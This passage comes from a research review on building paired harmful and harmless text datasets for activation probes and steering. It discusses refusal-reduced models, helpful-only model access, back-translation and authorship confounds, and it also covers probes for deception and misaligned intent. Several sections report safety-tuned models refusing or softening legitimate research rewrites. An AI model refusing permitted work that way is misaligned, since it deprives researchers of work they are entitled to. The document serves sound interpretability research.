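The refusal-reduced models' rewrites were about as useful as the human ones, and human raters judged the larger model's to be better. Refusals fell to zero, but the unmodified 8B model had refused only 94 posts (0.5%) without examples and 22 (0.1%) with them. With so few refusals to remove, it isn't surprising that the unmodified models did about as well. For the 70B model, the unmodified version had the better automatic score, but human raters preferred the refusal-reduced one.

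The ten examples made a bigger difference. Without them, the human rating for the refusal-reduced 70B model fell from 0.762 to 0.635, and its automatic similarity score fell from 0.594 to 0.509. Moskovskiy and colleagues also noted that the examples may have taught the models to change only the most toxic part of a post. Researchers want that restraint in a concept-preserving rewrite, and good examples may be an easier way to get it than a different model.

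### Toxic rewrites from refusal-reduced models

Safety-tuned models already write civil versions of toxic text well. The same three researchers, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko, later tried the opposite task. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (2025), they used refusal-reduced models to turn neutral text into toxic text, to test whether a detoxification dataset could do without real toxic posts.

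The researchers used five models: two from the Llama 3 family, two from Qwen3, and Cogito v1. Each model rewrote the civil half of ParaDetox and the negative film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, which produced ten datasets of toxic and neutral pairs. As before, the researchers trained BART on each dataset and tested it on real toxic posts.

All ten datasets scored lower than the human data, which scored 0.481. Those made from ParaDetox scored 0.022 to 0.053 lower, and those made from film reviews 0.119 to 0.159 lower. The smallest gaps may not mean much, since the human baselines in the two papers differ by 0.037, but it is unlikely that all ten would fall short by chance. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4.1 also preferred the outputs of the model trained on human data 51% to 62% of the time, excluding ties.

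The models complied, but the result was still worse. A model that never refuses may write a poor version of the harmful text, because removing its refusals doesn't teach it how people insult each other.

Pletenev and colleagues blame the synthetic data's narrow vocabulary. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic datasets had between 293 and 386. One Qwen3 model used a single swear word 15,413 times, while the most common term in the human data appeared 6,080 times. The models tended to make a sentence toxic by repeatedly adding the same word, which resembles the caricatures in the role-play studies.

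Their figures support this explanation only in part. Among the five datasets made from ParaDetox, the number of different insults barely correlates with the joint score. The dataset with the fewest different insults (293) scored 0.451, while one of the film-review datasets had 386, nearly as many as the human data, but scored only 0.338. Repetition also varied by model. The top swear word made up 56% of the uses of the five most common terms for the Qwen3 model, but 41% for Llama 3 8B, about the same as in the human data (42%). The prompt had also asked the models to add profanity if possible, which explains some of the swearing.

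Film reviews are a different kind of text from the test posts, which probably explains much of their larger gap. Pletenev and colleagues add that making an already negative sentence toxic often distorted its meaning, and similarity scores did fall sharply on those datasets.

These models had to invent the toxicity, and the study compared the abuse they wrote with real posts from the toxic half of ParaDetox. A concept-preserving rewrite should be easier, because the source text already contains the insult or the lie and the rewriter only has to keep it. But the study didn't grade how toxic each rewrite was, so it doesn't show whether refusal-reduced models reach the right strength.

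If researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from a similar dataset, it would partly track the repeated swear word, because most of the toxic texts would contain that word and the neutral texts would not. The direction would pass a test on more rewrites from the same model but could still miss a polite threat.

A model that always complies can do more damage than one that often refuses. Suppose two models are each given 100 lies to rewrite.

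| | Safety-tuned model | Refusal-reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30 | 0 |
| Faithful rewrites | 63 | 55 |
| Weakened or distorted rewrites | 7 | 45 |
| Share of the dataset that is faulty | 10% | 45% |

The first model loses more texts, and the researcher has to check that the remaining texts aren't milder than the lost ones. But its faulty share, p in the earlier formula, is far smaller. A researcher who looked only at a log of refusals would have preferred the second model.

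### An older chat model in an activation study

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used model-written toxic paraphrases directly to compute activation directions. The study looked for the attention heads (small components within each layer) that cause a model to write toxic text, then shifted those heads' activations to reduce the toxicity. Finding the shift required pairs of sentences that differed only in toxicity, and existing datasets had few.

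Wang and colleagues first considered Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B as rewriters, but both often refused to write toxic text. Vicuna-13B, a chat model from 2023, usually complied. It doesn't count as a refusal-reduced model here, since no one had altered it to stop refusing. Wang and colleagues had it write a toxic and a non-toxic paraphrase of each sentence from two hate speech datasets. Using the same rewriter for both paraphrases was a good choice, because most of Vicuna's style should then cancel out in the subtraction.

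All of Vicuna's non-toxic paraphrases were valid. Of its toxic ones, 99.6% were valid for the implicit-hate dataset but only 88.4% for ToxiGen, which Wang and colleagues describe as more explicit and aggressive. They think Vicuna's safety training blocked some of the ToxiGen paraphrases. A researcher who picks an older model to avoid refusals may therefore still lose the most explicit and aggressive texts.

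The standard for a "valid" output was also low. The filter removed blank, irrelevant and nonsensical outputs, and the researchers read a random sample, but they don't report checking how toxic the paraphrases were. The paper does list average toxicity scores from an automatic classifier, which are 0.33 and 0.41 for the two parts of the new benchmark and 0.89 for ParaDetox. The first two scores may not cover the toxic paraphrases alone, and such classifiers can miss hate that contains no swearing, so the scores are a reason to check for softening but not evidence of it.

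The resulting intervention lowered the average toxicity of Llama-3-8B's outputs on ToxiGen from 0.25 to 0.18. It might also have worked with softened paraphrases. Weaker toxic texts give a shorter difference between the means, but the researchers multiplied that difference by an adjustable strength, and a higher strength could have compensated. They acknowledge that any biases in Vicuna could carry over into the steering vectors.

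### Evidence that the generator hardly matters

One result suggests that it matters little which model writes the research material. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for personality traits from a model's responses to five pairs of prompts per trait, where one prompt in each pair encouraged the trait and the other suppressed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts for the main experiments. The researchers then repeated the work with three small Qwen2.5 models as the prompt writers and steered Llama-3-8B with the resulting vectors.

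| Model that wrote the prompts | Average score on a personality benchmark |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1B | 8.93 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a single leading model, and even the weakest prompt writer beat simply asking for the trait, which scored 8.39. But the best and worst writers differ by 0.67 points, and the method's whole advantage over simple prompting is 1.21 points, so choosing the worst writer would have removed more than half of that advantage.

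The result is weak evidence about harmful concepts. The traits were the two ends of the Big Five personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary or nervous and calm, and none involved deception or malice. A safety-tuned model is unlikely to tone down a prompt that encourages someone to be sociable. All four models that wrote the prompts were ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the comparison tested the effects of size and skill but not of less refusal training. These models wrote short prompts, while the target model wrote the text used to compute the directions.

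In a separate test, "self-interested", the trait closest to a harmful one, resisted steering more than most of the others. The strongest steering raised its score only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100, while the score for "careless" rose from 2.8 to 96.2. Feng and colleagues attribute this resistance to safety training in the model they steered. The model may also have softened its own self-interested responses when the researchers collected them, which would have produced a poor vector. The paper doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. Its generator comparison reports only an average across five traits, which a 2-point drop on one trait would lower by just 0.4.

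### Who may use helpful-only models

A helpful-only model may seem like the best rewriter because it combines the skill of a leading model with little training to refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that a developer may teach a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, in which case no earlier version without refusals exists. The developer then has to make a helpful-only version separately. Its writing may differ from the public model's in ways besides refusal, so results from one may not hold for the other.

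Companies share such models with a few outside evaluators. When METR (2026), an organization that tests leading models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it a "railfree" version as well as the final one. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. An academic group that wanted to publish its rewrites might find similar terms hard to accept.

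The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies to give evaluation teams, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provision concerns evaluations of a company's own model, so it doesn't clearly cover a researcher who wants to use that model to reword lies for a study of a different one.

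Other programs relax the rules for a single field. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given cyber defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, which they use to find bugs and study malware. OpenAI also has a program for life-science researchers. After reviewing an applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use, OpenAI lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics, though they still block content related to weapons. A model that can discuss viruses more freely may be as restricted as before in writing a convincing fraud, so neither program clearly helps with rewriting deceptive text or hate speech.

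The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) says that Anthropic's program for outside safety researchers gives them free credit for using the company's models, typically $1,000, under the standard usage policies. It also mentions that Anthropic gave one outside safety researcher employee-level access, apparently as an individual arrangement. These statements don't mention rewriting text for interpretability as a purpose, so a researcher would have to ask Anthropic about it.

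Restricted access to helpful-only models also makes results harder to reproduce. Other teams can check the finished texts but usually can't produce new ones. With a refusal-reduced model, they can download the weights and run the same prompts, as long as someone keeps a copy.

### Usage policies and harmful data

Switching models changes which rules apply, but some always do. OpenAI's usage policies apply even to its approved life-science researchers. A company that sells access to a refusal-reduced model may have its own terms, and a model that runs on the researcher's own computers still comes with a license. Universities may also require an ethics review, particularly if people will read or rate the texts. Settling these questions before generating any text reduces the risk that a provider will suspend the account partway through, leaving a dataset rewritten by two different models.

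The risk from the texts themselves varies a lot. "We can confirm that every one of your files is secure" would not help a criminal, but a thousand fluent variations of a message that has already defrauded people might. A researcher can reduce the danger without weakening the concept by using invented companies and people, and by leaving out working links, account numbers and technical instructions. These changes need to be in both the source and the rewrite, or they will look like softening.

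Pletenev and colleagues released the code for producing and evaluating their toxic texts, and warned that others could misuse the techniques. Moskovskiy and colleagues promise in their introduction to release the generated datasets openly, but say in their ethics section that they will share the data only with researchers who ask. For an activation dataset, one compromise would be to publish the harmless half, the concept scores and the prompts, and to share the harmful half on request. Every model-written text should also carry a label with the rewriter's name and version, so that later users don't mistake it for human writing.

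## Human edits, fixed text and rewriting only the harmless half

The rewriters in the previous section all had to write something harmful. Researchers can avoid asking a safety-tuned model to do that. People can edit the texts, software can make small changes by rule, or a translation program can reword them. Researchers can also keep the text fixed and change the instruction before it, or have a model write only the harmless half of each pair. Each of these designs introduces a new nuisance variable.

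### Human edits

To make a contrastive pair by hand, an editor takes a harmful text and makes the smallest change that removes the harm. A second person labels the result without seeing the original, and the researcher discards edits that failed. This is slow and exposes the editors to abusive material.

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits by ChatGPT and two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Polyjuice. The edits were meant to flip a post's label by making sexist posts non-sexist, hateful posts harmless or harmless posts hateful. The researchers trained classifiers on a mix of original and edited posts and tested them on posts from other datasets. For hate speech, human edits produced the best classifiers, and ChatGPT's edits were a close second. For sexism, a mixture of human and automatic edits worked best.

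Two of the researchers then labeled 100 edits per model and task without seeing the originals. ChatGPT had failed to flip the label in 14% of the sexism cases and 42% of the hate speech cases, and the smaller models had failed in roughly 80%. In one example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing," which is still a stereotype. ChatGPT failed this often even though it made larger edits than people did, changing 12 to 15 tokens per text on average, compared with 2 to 7 for people.

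If an edit fails to remove the sexism from a post, harm remains in a text labeled harmless. Softening is a different error, which weakens the harm in a text labeled harmful. Both errors bring the two class means closer together and shorten the difference-of-means direction, so a researcher who sees only the shorter vector can't tell which half of the dataset to fix. For example, the vector would shrink to 86% of its length if 14% of the harmless texts kept the whole concept.

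The 42% figure for hate speech may also partly reflect caution. Nearly half of ChatGPT's hate speech edits were attempts to make a harmless post hateful, and a model that avoids writing hate would fail at those. The figure combines both directions, so we can't tell from it how much caution contributed. After removing stock refusals, Sen and colleagues still had a ChatGPT edit for over 98% of the posts in each direction, so refusals were not the main obstacle.

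Later studies found that models often fail to flip labels in harmless text as well. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had five Qwen and Llama models reverse the sentiment of film reviews, and 90 people judged samples of the results. The success rate ranged from 42% to 73%, depending on the model and method. Even the best judge model's estimate of the success rate was off by 23 percentage points on average, so people still had to check the labels. *iFlip* (2026) found that simpler methods often changed only some mentions of what they were meant to change, and that giving the model repeated feedback produced more complete edits. Incomplete editing is therefore a common fault, and safety tuning isn't needed to explain it.

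Human edits also introduce a nuisance variable. The quickest way to make a sexist sentence harmless is often to delete the word "women," and Sen and colleagues found that both people and ChatGPT favored deleting gender words. A direction computed from such pairs could partly track whether a text mentions women. To reduce this problem, researchers can add harmless texts about women, or ask editors to keep the reference to the group and change the claim about it.

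### Changes by rule

Software can swap names and dates, convert a paragraph to a list, add spelling mistakes, or lengthen a text with a neutral sentence. The researcher writes the rule, applies it to both halves of every pair, and reads a sample of the results. This takes little effort, never produces a refusal, and leaves every word outside the rule intact. But it can test very few kinds of change, because no simple rule can, for example, turn casual speech into formal prose.

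Even small edits can disturb a probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) added up to five typos to each prompt, such as hitting a neighboring key or ending a question with a period. An average of 3.33 typos per prompt was enough to show that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were fragile. Even without typos, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on datasets left out of their training. A researcher should therefore compare edited and unedited versions of the same texts, and make the same number of edits in both halves.

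A rule can also change the concept by accident. Swapping one first name for another is harmless in the backup message, but swapping the group named in a hateful post may change what kind of hate it expresses.

Some rules change the concept on purpose, as when Haller and colleagues used a software library to negate statements, which reverses their truth without a model writing a falsehood. If every false statement contains "not," however, a direction learned from the dataset may track negation. Jayabahu points to earlier research in which a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with a signal that depends on negation. Adding negated statements separated the two, so a dataset needs both true and false statements in affirmative and negated form.

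### Back-translation

Back-translation rewords a text by translating it into another language and back. A dedicated translation program has nothing that would make it refuse, but the result can still lose what made the original harmful.

*DetoxLLM* (2024) passed 1,000 pairs of toxic and civil texts through eight languages using NLLB, a translation model that isn't a safety-tuned assistant. A classifier rated only 22% of the toxic texts as toxic after translation through Amharic, 26% through German and 60% through Hindi. At least 97% of the civil texts stayed non-toxic in every language. Translation therefore weakened mainly the toxic texts, as a cautious rewriter does.

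*From One to Many* (2024) found the same tendency in 1,000 toxic comments, using a smaller NLLB model and a different toxicity scorer. Translating the comments mostly lowered their toxicity scores, and translating them back lowered the scores further, although translating back from Russian restored some toxicity. Newer systems may do better. *Omnilingual MT* reports that its systems preserve the toxicity of their sources, but it tested only for added toxicity.

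Using a chat model as the translator brings refusals back. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate some offensive posts. It refused more often when the prompt included translation guidelines, reaching up to 8% of requests on two datasets. The researchers think this is because the guidelines included an explicit instruction to preserve profanity.

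Back-translation nevertheless did well in *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), a study of extra training data for hate speech classifiers. The researchers kept half of each training set and replaced the other half with text from various sources. The table shows F1 on hateful posts, averaged over four datasets. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of hateful posts the classifier caught with the share of flagged posts that were hateful.

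| Source of the added text | BERT classifier | RoBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Back-translation through German | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Small T5 paraphrase model | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B, shown five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |

Both older methods matched or beat the GPT and Llama models, though Mistral did better than both methods with RoBERTa. The differences are slight, and two of the four language models are small. Li and colleagues suggest that safety tuning made the models' texts too mild, but they don't test this. They include no base or refusal-reduced versions of the same models, and they report toxicity scores for ToxiGAN and an older generator but not for the language models' texts.

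The starting material could explain the difference at least as well. Back-translation and T5 started from real toxic posts, so they could stay closer to how people on those sites write, while the GPT and Llama models had to compose new posts. Mistral's average scores were also higher when it was given five real posts than when it was given only descriptions of the categories.

A classifier may also benefit from varied wording even if back-translation removes some of the insults, so these results don't show that the method is faithful enough for an activation dataset.

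### Fixed text with a different instruction

The instructed-pair design takes few resources and doesn't use a rewriter, but the instruction is a nuisance variable. As Jayabahu notes, the label means "the instruction was deceptive," and in the game with allies and rivals, probes trained on these labels didn't consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers.

A researcher can weaken the link by including cases where obeying means answering truthfully and cases where it means lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the changes to their probe separately to see which mattered. They first took an existing truth probe and read the activation at the end of the turn instead of at the statement's last token. This change alone raised the AUROC on role-played falsehoods from 0.63 to 0.90, but the score on one test with a misleading cue was still only 0.16. Adding the questions that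 demanded wrong answers to the training data raised the scores on all three misleading-cue tests to 1.000, even with one of the three training topics left out.

### A human harmful half and a machine harmless half

The remaining design uses real harmful texts written by people and has a model write only the harmless partners. The model replaces the harmful element in each text while keeping the topic, length and structure, and researchers check that the result is harmless. For the backup lie, the model would write the honest reply, "Yesterday's files are gone." A model is unlikely to refuse this task, and the earlier comparison of synthetic datasets suggests that models write civil text better than toxic text. Some pairs already exist for toxicity, and *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) adds German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic to the available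 collections.

Matched partners matter because probes trained without them can learn how malicious requests are phrased instead of whether they are harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated malicious requests from ordinary ones with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions more freely, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

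The researchers conclude that the probes were relying on the form of the requests. However, authorship may have contributed to the result in the last step. The harmless training data in that step was Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model largely wrote, so GPT-4o's rewording may have made the requests resemble that data.

The main danger of this design is that the direction can reflect who wrote a text as well as whether it is deceptive. Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for deception and one for human style. Lies score 1 on the first and honest texts 0, while human texts score 1.5 on the second and machine texts 0. If people wrote all the lies and a model wrote all the honest counterparts, the class means are (1, 1.5) and (0, 0), and the direction, which is the difference between them, is (1, 1.5). An honest message from a person then scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while a machine-written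 lie scores 1. The honest message therefore ranks as more deceptive than the lie, although the direction would perfectly separate new pairs from the same pipeline. This is especially bad for detecting an AI's lies, because those lies will be machine-written.

Models represent authorship strongly enough for this to happen. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, found that a linear probe could separate human from machine text using Llama-3-8B's activations from about layer 6 onward. Ten to 100 examples were enough to train a good probe, and human texts scored as more machine-like the more heavily an AI had edited them. A typical activation dataset is large enough for a probe to learn this signal by accident.

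Fake-news detectors have had this problem. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on data in which every machine-written article was fake. One of them, RoBERTa-Large, caught nearly all the machine-written fakes but classified only 24% of true articles as true after ChatGPT had paraphrased them. By contrast, *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that detectors generally had more trouble spotting fake news after a model had paraphrased it.

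### Repairing the authorship confound

To make the repair, the researcher applies the same neutral edit to both texts in each pair, so that both have its style, and adds harmless texts written by people to the harmless class. In the example, suppose the edit reduces the style gap from 1.5 to 0.5, and people wrote half of the harmless texts in the final dataset. The table shows scores for new, unedited texts.

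| Text | No repair: (1, 1.5) | Same edit: (1, 0.5) | Same edit and human texts: (1, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lie | 3.25 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| Machine lie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human honest text | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Machine honest text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parts help, but neither removes authorship completely. For a difference of means, the remaining authorship effect is the style gap multiplied by the difference between the two classes' shares of human-written text, here 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. It reaches zero only if people wrote the same share of each class. A fitted probe may do better, since even a modest number of human-written honest texts makes authorship a poor predictor of the class.

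The neutral edit also sends the harmful text back through a rewriter, which may soften it, as GPT-4o mini did in *What's Taboo for You?*. It can also add a moral tone. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that after GPT-3.5 rewrote texts, classifiers more often judged the writers to have strong moral concerns. Spelling and formatting software is safer, though it removes less style. After any stronger edit, both halves need the blind scoring described earlier.

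Even a thorough edit may not hide where a text came from. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a single model paraphrased answers from several others, and classifiers trained on the paraphrases still identified the original model about as well as before. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) found that paraphrasing cut a classifier's accuracy at naming the source model from 98.7% to 53.1% when it had trained only on unedited text, but a classifier trained with examples of the rewriting methods scored above 99%. A direction computed from edited text also draws on edited examples, so it could still pick up traces of the source model.

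In the same study, a detector separated human from machine text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting. Only the machine texts were rewritten, and they were summaries while the human texts were extracts, so the result doesn't test whether rewriting both sides would work. It does show that disguising only the harmless half is not enough.

The human texts in the harmless class are therefore the more dependable part of the repair. Su and colleagues did the reverse, adding machine-paraphrased true articles to their training data. RoBERTa-Large's accuracy rose from 24% to 91% on such articles and from 78% to 84% on human-written fakes. These were text classifiers, so the size of the benefit for an activation direction is unknown.

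### Choosing a design for each concept

| Design | Toxicity | Deception | Misaligned intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | Good, if editors keep the group the text mentions | Good, if editors see the context | Good, but slow for long transcripts |
| Changes by rule | Good for format and spelling | Good for format; negation can reverse simple facts | Good for names and format |
| Back-translation | Poor, because insults often disappear | Unmeasured; hedges and motives need checking | Unmeasured; motives need checking |
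| Fixed text, new instruction | Poor, because the harm is in the words | Good, if obedience varies separately | Good, if the role varies separately |
| Human harmful half, machine harmless half | Good, with the authorship repair | Limited by the supply of verified lies | Poor, because few human examples exist |

These ratings are judgments based on the evidence above, most of which comes from classifiers and toxic text. Real toxic posts are plentiful, so researchers have little need to have a model write them. A sensible starting point would be toxic human posts paired with checked harmless counterparts, plus some harmless human posts on the same subjects.

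For deception, fixed text is the easiest way to start, but it needs a second dataset of actual lies to show that the direction tracks more than an instruction. People should edit the second dataset, because neither a translator nor a simple rule can check a lie's context.

Misaligned intent is harder because the speaker is usually an AI and human-written examples are mostly fiction. One way around this is to vary the description of the speaker. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) computed activations under harmful and harmless personas and found that the main axis of variation separated the two groups cleanly. For deception and sycophancy, that axis also worked as a classifier on several unseen datasets. The axis might still track villainous role-play instead of a hidden goal, so the harmless personas should include some equally dramatic characters.

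Researchers can also pair transcripts in which a model misbehaved during tests with transcripts in which the same model behaved well. One model then wrote both halves of each pair, so the halves don't differ in authorship.
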